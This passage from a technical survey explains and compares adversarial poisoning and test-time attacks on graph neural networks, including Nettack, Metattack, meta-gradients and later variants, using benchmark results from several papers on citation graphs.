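Tuning matters about as much as retraining. When Ngo and colleagues skipped tuning each model's settings on validation data, the attacks' success rates rose or fell by 5.2 points on average. A gap of four or five points between two papers' results can therefore come from the set-up alone.

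### Nodes with many links

In the original experiment, nodes with many links were hardly safer than the rest. After retraining, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of the targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than 100. In the benchmark, nodes with many links were much harder to attack. With fixed weights, the three strongest attacks fooled the undefended models on 88% of the nodes in Cora with one link, 61% of those with five, 31% of those with ten and 18% of those with 15. After retraining, the attacks' success rates on the best-connected targets ranged from 5% to 28%, depending on the attack.

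The budgets explain most of the disagreement. Zügner and colleagues let the attacker make up to 102 changes to a node with 100 links, while Ngo and colleagues never allow more than five. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of changes needed to fool a model about one node was usually proportional to the node's number of links. A well-connected node is therefore as easy to attack as any other if the budget grows with its number of links, and much harder if the budget is fixed. Which rule is more realistic depends on the attacker. For example, someone who controls five fake accounts can add five links to a target, however many it already has.

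The choice of targets matters for the same reason. Most studies follow Nettack in targeting a mix of wide-margin, narrow-margin and random nodes. In a sparse citation network, this selects few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues found that choosing some targets by degree lowered the attacks' success rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

### Other graphs, defences and a naive attack

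Nettack's weakness on graphs whose links tend to join different classes persists after retraining. With one edge, Nettack fooled a retrained GCN on 2.8% of the targets in Squirrel and 7.9% in Chameleon. FGA fooled the retrained GCN on 63.9% and 66.4%, so Nettack's low rates don't mean that these graphs protect against attacks in general.

In Ngo and colleagues' detailed results, retraining usually makes attacks on defended models more effective too. Averaged over the seven attacks with one change, it raised the error rate under all nine defences on Cora and Citeseer, and under four of the seven that they could run on PubMed. Most of the increases were small. With GNNGuard, which gives little weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, the error rate on Cora rose from 7.4% to 8.2%. For Nettack alone, with five changes, the success rate against GNNGuard on Cora rose from 25.1% to 28.4%. Their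 summary instead reports that defences reduced Nettack's average success rate from 49.1% to 32.2% with fixed weights, and from 53.6% to 23.6% after retraining, which would mean that retraining helps a defended model. This is probably an error in the summary.

The naive attack, L¹D-RND, adds or removes a link at each change, with equal probability. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes not linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one whose neighbourhood has the largest features. It doesn't train a surrogate or compute gradients.

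On undefended models and homophilous graphs, this was the weakest of the seven attacks. One possible reason is that the GCN's formula gives a neighbour with many links a small weight in the sum. But against defended models on the same graphs, it had the highest success rate in 18 of 45 settings after retraining. It did especially well against a defence called GRAND (unrelated to the attack of the same name), which trains on randomly altered copies of the data. With two changes on Cora and fixed weights, it made GRAND misclassify 63% of the targets, compared with 30% for Nettack. Ngo and colleagues suspect that defences are designed for carefully optimised edges and work poorly against cruder ones. Whatever the reason, Nettack's success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the same budget.

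### Test-time changes reused as poison

In both sets of experiments, "poisoning" means retraining a model on changes that the attacker computed against a surrogate with fixed weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues did the same in their tests on single nodes, reusing the test-time changes for poisoning, and they describe this as common practice. They attacked nodes with one to 25 links, using budgets of up to twice the target's degree.

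For attacks on a whole graph, they also ran training-aware attacks, which they say "almost always outperform" reused test-time changes. This doesn't show that the same holds for a single target, because an attack on a whole graph makes hundreds of changes, many of them close to labelled nodes, and so has far more opportunity to change the weights.

Changes computed against one trained model can also fail after retraining. ProGNN is a defence that adjusts the graph's edges while it trains. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that changes computed against one trained ProGNN worked on a new one only if it started from the same random seed. They solved this by training several models with different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen one at each step. The resulting attack accounts for chance differences between models, but it still does not account for how the attacker's own edges alter the training.

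Strong evidence shows that the test-time changes made by direct attacks on an undefended GCN survive retraining. The original budget is too large to show how much a training-aware attack on one node would add. Nettack left 1% of the targets in Cora-ML correctly classified, so a better attack had almost nothing to gain. With a budget of one edge, roughly two thirds of the targets withstand Nettack, so a better attack could gain much more.

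With a budget of one edge, an experimenter could find the best training-aware attack by trying everything:

1. Take a target in Cora and flip each of the 2,707 possible edges between it and another node, one at a time. Train ten GCNs on each altered graph and record the target's average margin. The edge with the lowest margin is the best training-aware choice.
2. Test the same 2,707 flips on GCNs trained on the clean graph, without retraining. The edge with the lowest margin is the best test-time choice.
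3. Train new GCNs, with random seeds that neither search used, on the two chosen graphs and on the clean one.

The difference between the two attacked graphs would show how much an attack gains by accounting for retraining, and the clean graph would be the control that the benchmark lacks. The surrogates in the benchmark took about a second to train on Cora. At that speed, the search would take seven and a half hours per target, or 16 days for 50 targets on one processor. It would be easy to split across several processors. An indirect attack has millions of possible edges to choose from, and even a budget of two edges allows millions of pairs. These are too many to test by retraining, so the attacker has to estimate the effect of retraining instead of measuring it.

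## Poisoning a GCN by differentiating through its training

Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) estimates the effect of retraining by differentiating through it. For every pair of nodes, it computes how slightly strengthening or weakening the edge between them would change a newly trained model's errors. It then adds or removes the edge that looks most damaging. Unlike Nettack, it is a global attack.

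### The graph as a hyperparameter

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate. One way to improve it is to train the model, differentiate the final loss with respect to the hyperparameter, and adjust the hyperparameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing this derivative, called a meta-gradient, requires differentiating through every training step. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix $A$ as the hyperparameter and adjust it to make the trained model worse. They note that Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned linear classifiers this way in 2017 but had little success against deep networks.

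Suppose training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

The graph enters every step, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it. By the chain rule, the meta-gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}}_{\text{weights fixed}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}}_{\text{through the weights}}.$$

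The direct part is what a test-time attacker would compute. The part through the weights requires $d\theta_T/dA$, which the attacker finds by "unrolling" the training, that is, differentiating it one step at a time:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

The recursion starts from zero because the initial weights don't depend on the graph. Its last term is the derivative of a gradient, so Metattack needs second derivatives. The part of the gradient that comes through the weights is zero for an edge that affects no labelled node's loss.

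### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and the graph contains one labelled and one unlabelled node. Summing over the neighbourhood gives both nodes the same input, $g = 0.5$, so the model predicts $gw$ for each. The correct label is 1, and the training loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(gw-1)^2$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $g(gw-1)$, which equals $-0.5$ at $w=0$. One gradient descent step of size 1 from $w=0$ gives $w = 0.5$ and a prediction of 0.25.

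After one training step $w$ is equal to $g$, so the prediction for the unlabelled node is $g^2$ and its derivative with respect to $g$ is $2g = 1.0$. An attacker who ignores training and keeps $w$ fixed at 0.5 would get a derivative of 0.5, and so miss half of the effect of changing $g$.

More training changes the answer. After $T$ steps the prediction is $1-(1-g^2)^T$, which gives the following values at $g = 0.5$.

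| Training steps | Prediction | Derivative with $w$ fixed | Derivative through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.37 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.89 | 0.75 |
| Convergence | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At convergence, $w = 1/g$, so the prediction is 1 whatever $g$ is. The direct part of the derivative is 2 and the part through the weight is −2, so retraining cancels the change. An attacker who held $w$ fixed would count only the direct part and wrongly conclude that this model is the most sensitive in the table.

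The cancellation depends on the change reaching both nodes equally. If the labelled node has input $g_L$ and the unlabelled node has input $g_U$, the fully trained weight is $1/g_L$ and the prediction for the unlabelled node is $g_U/g_L$. Raising only $g_L$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers this prediction from 1 to 0.83, although $g_U$ stays at 0.5. If $w$ were fixed, the change would not affect this prediction. A poisoning attacker can therefore do damage by making the labelled nodes unrepresentative of the others.

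### What the attacker maximises

The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their labels. Zügner and Günnemann try two substitutes for the missing loss.

Meta-Train maximises the training loss on the labelled nodes, because a model with a high training error will probably do badly on other nodes too. However, a model can fit its training nodes perfectly and still generalise poorly, and this objective does not reward an attack for causing that.

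Meta-Self uses self-training. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph, predicts the missing labels, and treats these predictions as the true labels when computing the attack loss on the unlabelled nodes. The training that the attack simulates still uses only the known labels, as the victim's training will.

Meta-Self was stronger than Meta-Train when the attacker changed 5% of the edges. With 10% changed, Meta-Train did more damage to a GCN on Cora-ML and PolBlogs. Knowing the true labels did not consistently help the attacker. With 5% of edges changed, it made the attack weaker on Cora-ML and stronger on PolBlogs. Wrong guesses about the labels are therefore probably not what limits Meta-Self.

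### Choosing the edges

Metattack uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack, but keeps the softmax. Meta-Self proceeds as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and predict the labels of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start again from random weights and train for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Compute the attack loss and differentiate it back through all 100 steps, which gives one number $\nabla_{uv}$ for every pair of nodes.
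4. Score each pair by $S(u,v) = \nabla_{uv}\,(1-2A_{uv})$. This keeps the sign for an absent edge, which the attacker could add, and reverses it for an existing edge, which the attacker could remove.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score, unless this would leave a node without links or fail Nettack's test on the degree distribution. In that case, take the next best pair.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

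Nettack can calculate the exact effect of a flip because its weights stay fixed. No exact formula exists for the effect after training, so Metattack has to rely on gradients, which have the errors described earlier.

Metattack can also change binary node features. On Citeseer, with a budget equal to 10% of the edges, a GCN misclassified 37.2% of the nodes when the attacker could change both words and edges, and 38.6% when it could change only edges. The uncertainty is about one percentage point on each figure, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, the gradient sometimes ranks a worse change above a better one, because an attacker who always picked the best change would do at least as well with more options. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) also concentrates on edges, on the grounds that structural poisoning has proved more effective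 than feature poisoning.

### The cost and the cheaper versions

Each flip takes time proportional to $T N^2$, for $T$ training steps and $N$ nodes. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget takes nearly 40,000 training steps, and the attacker also computes derivatives for every pair of nodes. Memory grows with $N^2 + T|\theta|$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. The second term comes from storing the weights from every step. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at about 20,000 nodes.

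They test two ways to save computation. The first-order approximation trains the surrogate and then treats its final weights as constants, which leaves only the direct part of the gradient. The other approximation adds up the direct gradients from every step of training:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\lambda\,\nabla_A \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A \mathcal L_{\text{self}}\big(f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A)\big)\Big).$$

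The tilde in $\tilde\theta_t$ means the weights are treated as constants when differentiating, $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ is the loss on the predicted labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two objectives. The sum favours edges that raise the loss throughout training, not only at the end. Computing it requires no second derivatives or stored weights, but takes about as many operations as the full version.

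On PubMed, this approximation with $\lambda = 0$ and 30 training steps raised a GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%. A random attack that used the true labels raised it to 15.3%.

Simulating fewer training steps also saves time, but the effect on the attack is hard to predict. With ten steps instead of 100, Meta-Self did more damage to a GCN on Cora-ML (29.7% errors instead of 24.5%) and less on Citeseer (29.9% instead of 34.6%). The one-weight example suggests why the number of steps could matter, since both the size of the derivative and the balance between its two parts changed during training.

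*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) handles larger graphs by cutting them into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes, attacking each piece separately, and putting all the changes into the full graph. On a Reddit graph with 231,443 nodes, using Metattack to change 0.05% of the edges, or about 5,800, lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 95.17% to 95.04%. Because the budget was very small, this shows that the attack can run on a graph this large, but not that it does serious damage there.

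### Results with 5% of edges changed

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes, attacked five random splits of each graph, and trained every victim model ten times per attack. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the changed graph.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order gradient, ignoring training | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
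| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Nettack, adapted | – | 31.9 | – |
| Summed gradients, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") is a baseline that uses every true label to randomly remove edges only within classes and add them only between classes. Even with these labels, it did much less damage than Meta-Self. The first-order gradient attack did less damage than DICE on all three graphs, and none on Citeseer.

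The adapted Nettack suggests that accounting for training is less essential than those two baselines make it look. For every change, Zügner and Günnemann picked a random unlabelled node and used Nettack to find the best flip against it. This was so slow that it finished within three days only on Citeseer, the sparsest of the three graphs. Although Nettack was not designed for this use and does not account for training, it increased errors there by more than half as much as Meta-Self did. Some of the first-order attack's weakness must therefore come from something other than ignoring training, such as misleading gradients or a poor choice of loss.

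Adapted Nettack also did better against DeepWalk on Citeseer. It raised DeepWalk's error rate from 34.8% to 41.2%, while Meta-Self barely changed it, at 34.6%. DeepWalk trains very differently from the surrogate, so a perturbation that exploits a GCN's training needn't affect it. On PolBlogs, however, Meta-Self raised DeepWalk's error rate from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than guessing between the two classes.

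Yoon and colleagues tested more fairly whether accounting for training helps, by comparing Metattack with PGD, which doesn't differentiate through training. Each attack changed 5% of the edges, and they then trained a new GCN on the altered graph. The table shows the GCN's accuracy after each attack, with PGD using the better of two losses.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
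| None | 83.6 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 95.0 |
| PGD | 80.6 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 78.2 |
| Metattack | 76.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 76.6 |

Metattack removed between 2.2 and 2.7 times as much accuracy as PGD on the three citation graphs, but nearly the same amount on PolBlogs. So for global attacks on citation graphs, there is a large practical difference between the test-time and training-aware algorithms that Liu, Si and colleagues distinguished in 2019. A test-time attack with a better loss might narrow the gap, but such attacks rarely closed it in the tests of Mujkanovic and colleagues.

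The attack's effect depends heavily on its budget. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate only from 16.6% to 17.0% when it changed 1% of edges (about 80), but to 34.5% when it changed 10%. The effect also depends on how much of the graph the attacker sees. When Metattack saw a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and had a 10% budget, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose to only 21.2%. On Citeseer it was 28.7%, practically the same as without an attack.

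### A classifier that ignores the graph

Zügner and Günnemann also compared the poisoned models with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained only on the words of each paper and not on the citation links. On the clean Citeseer graph, both the GCN and the Column Network were more accurate than this baseline. After Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, both were less accurate than the baseline, so ignoring the citations gave better results than using the poisoned graph.

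The citations in Citeseer didn't help much to begin with, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. The Column Network scored 67.8% after the attack and the GCN scored 71.5% before it, so the baseline must lie between those figures, and the links had added less than four percentage points to the GCN's score. On a graph where the links contribute more, an attacker would have to do much more damage to make them useless.

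### Which edges Metattack changes

On Cora-ML, about four fifths of Meta-Self's changes were additions.

| Change | Same class (%) | Different classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge removed | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| Edge added | 9.4 | 71.4 |

Most changes thus make papers on different topics look related, which undermines the homophily that a GCN relies on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because every change that DICE makes is of this kind and DICE does little harm. Zügner and Günnemann looked for other patterns and found that the added edges were slightly more likely to join nodes that had few links and were far apart in the graph. But no measure clearly separated these edges from ordinary ones, so it remained unclear why they did so much harm.

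Yoon and colleagues found a much clearer pattern by checking which nodes had labels. They labelled 10% of the nodes in Citeseer and averaged the number of flips over several runs.

| Attack | Two labelled nodes | One labelled, one unlabelled | Two unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

Nearly all of Metattack's flips involve a labelled node, although only about 19% of all node pairs include one. A random attack such as DICE makes most of its flips between unlabelled nodes, which probably explains much of its weakness.

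The pattern follows from the two parts of the meta-gradient. Yoon and colleagues measured both and found that the direct part was about equally large for all three kinds of pair, while the training part was much larger for pairs with a labelled node. Only labelled nodes appear in the training loss, so the attacker changes the weights most easily by tampering with their neighbourhoods. When Yoon and colleagues froze the surrogate's weights, the attack flipped more edges between unlabelled nodes and became much weaker. This agrees with what Zügner and Günnemann concluded after swapping clean and poisoned weights, that their attack, Metattack, works mainly by making training produce bad weights.

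### Attempts to improve on Metattack

Yoon and colleagues consider this concentration on labelled nodes a bias, because Metattack ignores edges between unlabelled nodes even where changing them would do more harm. Their attack, Metacon, adds a term for the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training loss. This term is lower when the surrogate makes similar predictions for a node in the original graph and in a randomly altered copy, while keeping its predictions spread over the classes. The unlabelled nodes then influence the weights, so the meta-gradient accounts for their edges.

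The victim in these experiments still trains only on the labelled nodes, so Metacon simulates its training less faithfully than Metattack does. If Metacon nevertheless works better, this may be because Metattack's gradient overestimates the effect of changing edges near labelled nodes.

AtkSE, the attack in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, tries to make the gradients more reliable. It averages the gradient over the interval from 0 to 1 and also reduces the effect of randomness in training. Across 500 retrainings of the surrogate from different initial weights, the gradients of two edges averaged about 0.004 and 0.007. Flipping the second edge did more damage, but the gradients varied so much that a single run could rank the first edge higher. Averaging over many surrogates would take too much computation, so AtkSE adds 0.8 times the previous round's gradient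 to the current one, which smooths out the randomness without extra training.

GraD, introduced in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), changes the attack loss. If a model gives a node's presumed class probability $p$, the cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, and its derivative has size $1/p$. A node with $p = 0.1$ therefore gets a weight of 10 in the gradient and one with $p = 0.4$ a weight of 2.5, although the model already misclassifies the first. GraD lowers $p$ directly instead of $\ln p$, which gives every node the same weight. Geisler and colleagues found the same problem in global test-time attacks and addressed it with their tanh loss.

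All three attacks beat Metattack in their developers' own tests. Yoon and colleagues also retested AtkSE and GraD. The next table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy a retrained GCN lost to each attack than to Metattack when 5% of edges were changed. Negative numbers mean Metattack was stronger.

| Attack | Tested by | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
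| AtkSE | Its developers | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| AtkSE | Yoon and colleagues | −2.6 | −4.2 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| GraD | Its developers | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| GraD | Yoon and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Metacon-D | Its developers | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

AtkSE's improvements disappeared in the retest, and so did most of GraD's. This may be partly because Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected component of each graph, which leaves 2,110 of the 3,312 papers in the version of Citeseer that GraD's developers used. But that can't explain the PolBlogs results, since both groups used the same 1,222 nodes there. Yoon and colleagues also tuned Metacon but ran its rivals with the settings from the original papers, so Metacon's small lead needs an independent test too.

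Metacon-D, the version in the table, used 6.3 GB of memory on Cora, compared with 5.5 GB for Metattack. Another version, which compares all pairs of nodes, used 22.4 GB and was about equally effective.

### Revising earlier choices

Metattack, AtkSE, GraD and Metacon are all greedy, so they never undo a flip that turns out to be a poor choice. Mujkanovic and colleagues' Meta-PGD avoids this by searching as PGD does. At each step, it trains the model on the graph with fractional edges and differentiates through that training to get the meta-gradient.

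Mujkanovic and colleagues report that Meta-PGD is often stronger than Metattack, but its search can get stuck when it starts from the clean graph, so they sometimes start from a perturbation that another attack has found. The popular Adam optimiser can weaken Metattack, and switching to plain gradient descent can make it more effective. *When Witnesses Defend* (2024), which tests a defence, treats Meta-PGD as a harder test than ordinary PGD and uses it alongside Meta-Self. For PubMed, it replaces Meta-Self with the approximate version to save memory and time.

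Xu and colleagues had proposed a method that avoids unrolling and takes less computation. Their min-max attack trains the weights for 20 steps on the current graph, then holds them fixed for one PGD step on the edges, and repeats. With 5% of edges changed, it raised a retrained GCN's error rate to 30.8% on Cora, compared with 29.6% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, its better variant reached 39.6%, compared with 39.7% for Meta-Self.

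Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't quite fair, because their alternating procedure may leave the weights poorly trained, which would itself cause errors. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider the method weaker than reusing a test-time attack. The one-weight example shows how the method could fail. The attacker updates $w$ for each new graph but treats it as fixed when differentiating, so even at convergence it computes a derivative of 2 when the true value is 0.

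Researchers have since applied parts of Metattack to other kinds of retraining. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) studies models that "unlearn", which means their operator updates the weights to remove the influence of deleted data. The attacker adds nodes whose later removal will harm the model. As in Meta-Self, the attacker trains a surrogate and uses its predictions in place of the missing labels, but estimates the changed weights in one step instead of unrolling the whole procedure. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) applies Metattack itself to language models that take a graph as part of their input. Metattack selects edges by simulating the training of a linear GCN, and the experimenters use those edges to retrain the component that translates the graph for the language model.

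## Attacks on a whole graph: is the damage in the weights or in the graph?

A model retrained on a poisoned graph can make errors because its weights are bad or because the graph it predicts on contains the attacker's edges. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to run clean weights on the poisoned graph and poisoned weights on the clean graph.

### Swapping the weights

Zügner and Günnemann did this for Metattack. They let it change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, or about 1,995. They then trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and ran each of them on both graphs.

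| Weights trained on | Accuracy on the clean graph | Accuracy on the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Poisoned graph | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Swapping the graph lowers accuracy by two or three percentage points, while swapping the weights lowers it by 33 or 34. More than nine tenths of the total loss therefore comes from the weights. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that Metattack works by "derailing" the training.

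*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) reports a similar test on more graphs, but does not run the poisoned weights on the clean graph. Metattack changed 20% of the edges, and Nettack attacked single nodes directly, with a budget equal to each target's number of links. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent, measured on the whole test set for Metattack and on the targets for Nettack.

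| Attack and graph | No attack | Changed graph, old weights | Changed graph, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora | 83.1 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Metattack, Citeseer | 75.3 | 73.3 | 49.4 |
| Nettack, Cora | 82.8 | 23.9 | 18.3 |
| Nettack, Citeseer | 72.8 | 26.7 | 20.6 |

The two attacks are almost opposites. Nettack does most of its damage before anyone retrains, while Metattack does almost none until then.

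On Cora, a GCN trained on the clean graph scored 81.3% when tested on the graph altered by Metattack, while a neural network that ignored the links scored 64.6%. The altered citations were therefore still useful to a model with good weights. Even when a poisoned GCN does worse than a classifier that ignores the graph, as happened on Citeseer in Zügner and Günnemann's tests, the links may still be informative.

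How much damage Metattack does after retraining is less certain. *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 60.3% on Cora instead of 32.0%, with the same graph, budget and share of labelled nodes. The optimiser used in the simulated training may partly explain the difference, since the choice of optimiser can make Metattack considerably weaker or stronger.

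### A separate attack for each purpose

Erdogan and colleagues compared test-time attacks and poisoning differently. They ran PR-BCD, which searches random blocks of node pairs, once against fixed weights and once in a training-aware form. Each attack could therefore choose the edges that suited its own purpose. The budget was 5% of the edges, the training set had 20 labelled nodes per class, and the test set contained 10% of all nodes. In the combined attack, which they call "symbiotic", the attacker spends half the budget before training and half after. These are the accuracies of a GCN:

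| Graph and setting | No attack | Test-time | Poisoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, transductive | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Cora, inductive | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Citeseer, transductive | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Citeseer, inductive | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| PubMed, transductive | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

On Cora and Citeseer, the two kinds of attack did about equal damage when the test nodes were in the training graph. When the test nodes arrived after training, poisoning lowered accuracy by only five to seven points, while the test-time attack was as strong as before. On PubMed, poisoning was far stronger and left the GCN less accurate than random guessing among the three classes.

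In Erdogan and colleagues' results, the test-time attack was stronger than poisoning in 26 of the 35 combinations of model, graph and setting. Poisoning was stronger in eight, seven of them on PubMed, and one was a tie. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* states as a general fact that poisoning attacks do more damage than test-time attacks, which these results don't support.

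Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect poisoning to be at least as strong as a test-time attack. A poisoning attacker could make the same changes around the test nodes as a test-time attacker. Training would then go almost normally, and the model would fail when it made predictions on the altered graph. But this argument concerns the best possible poisoning attack, which an algorithm may not find. It also assumes that the test nodes are already in the graph, so it doesn't apply to nodes that arrive later.

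### Why more test nodes protect against test-time attacks

When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of test nodes while keeping the budget at 5%, all the attacks became weaker, but the test-time attack weakened the most. With very few test nodes, every attack could reduce accuracy to zero.

With fixed weights, an edge can change predictions only in its own neighbourhood. In the main experiment on PubMed, the attacker had about 2,216 changes for 1,972 test nodes, or roughly one each. If every node were a test node, there would be about one change for every nine nodes. Poisoning is less limited by distance because it changes the weights, which are shared by all predictions. A few edges near labelled nodes can affect the classification of papers far away in the graph.

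PubMed is especially exposed because only 60 of its 19,717 nodes had labels. If each change touched one labelled node, the attacker could make 37 changes per labelled node, whereas the average node has between four and five links. Erdogan and colleagues also attribute the severe damage on PubMed to its small share of labels, and suggest that the attacker can block the flow of information from labelled nodes to the rest of the graph.

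### Combining the two attacks

Erdogan and colleagues' combined attacker first turns the clean graph $G$ into a training graph $\hat G$, and later turns $\hat G$ into the graph $G^*$ on which the model makes its predictions:

$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G^*)\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big), \qquad G^* = \arg\max_{\tilde G \in \Phi(\hat G)} \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde G)\big).$$

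Two methods approximate a solution. The sequential method uses half the budget for an ordinary poisoning attack and the other half for a test-time attack after the model has trained. The joint method simulates the later test-time attack at each step of the poisoning search and measures the loss on the resulting graph.

The joint attack, which plans ahead, was stronger in more cases, but the difference was often within one standard error. Simulating the test-time attack for longer made no significant difference. The results above use whichever version did more damage.

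In the inductive setting on Cora, spending the whole budget on poisoning lowered accuracy by only seven points, yet moving half of a test-time attacker's budget to poisoning lowered accuracy from 0.42 to 0.30. The poisoned weights may have left many nodes correctly classified but with narrower margins, so that fewer edge changes were enough to flip their predictions at test time. If so, accuracy on the clean graph understates the damage to the weights.

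Splitting the budget doesn't always make an attack stronger. Against GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, the test-time attack alone reduced accuracy on Cora to 0.22, while the combined attack reduced it only to 0.29.

### Where the attacks place their edges

*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reported that Metattack's changes are densest near the training set, and Yoon and colleagues later traced this pattern to the part of the gradient that runs through training. Li and colleagues tested how an edge's location relates to the kind of damage it does. They used PGD to change 10% of Cora's edges, once to raise the loss on the labelled nodes and once to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using predicted labels. The GCN's accuracy without an attack was 83.6%.

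| Loss that PGD raises | Changes between two test nodes | Accuracy with old weights (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On labelled nodes | 0.2% | 83.4 | 77.9 |
| On unlabelled nodes | 74% | 81.9 | 83.6 |

Changes near labelled nodes did harm only after retraining, while those among test nodes did harm only when the model kept its original weights. The choice of loss also explains why Li and colleagues found that PGD concentrates on labelled nodes, whereas Yoon and colleagues found most of its changes between unlabelled ones.

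Most of Metattack's edges join a labelled node to a test node, so they could do harm in either direction. Li and colleagues tested each direction separately by making these edges one-way. The attack did more damage than ordinary Metattack when only the labelled nodes received information through the edges, but was much weaker when only the test nodes did. This is good evidence that the harm comes through training.

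It is less clear why the same edges do so little to a fixed model. Li and colleagues say this is because the attack barely changes the test nodes' surroundings. But with a 20% budget on Cora, 919 of Metattack's 1,013 changes had a test node at one end, so almost half of the 1,988 test nodes could have had a changed link. Metattack may have reused the same few test nodes. The GCN's formula may also limit the damage, since a labelled node that has gained several links counts for less in each neighbour's sum.

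The location of the changes also explains only part of the damage to training. Li and colleagues ran Meta-Train, the version of Metattack that raises the loss on labelled nodes, with and without the part of the gradient that runs through training. Both versions made nearly all their changes at labelled nodes, and they split those changes almost identically between labelled and test neighbours. The full version lowered accuracy on Cora by 10.2 points, while the version without that part of the gradient lowered it by only 3.6. Differentiating through training must therefore help the attacker choose among the edges near labelled nodes.

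The attacker also needs to know which nodes have labels. When Li and colleagues withheld this information, Metattack and PGD did little more damage than random changes.

Where Metattack places its edges depends on how many nodes are labelled. When 10% of Cora's nodes had labels, it made only three of its 505 changes between test nodes and lowered accuracy by 11.9 points. When half had labels, it spread its changes almost evenly and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. When 90% had labels, it concentrated on the few test nodes and lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the relative sizes of the labelled and test groups, because a fixed number of edges changes the average neighbourhood more in a small group than in a large one. If they are right, Metattack's damage may move from the weights to the graph as the share of labelled nodes grows. Zügner and Günnemann did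 not test this, because they swapped the weights only with 10% of the nodes labelled.

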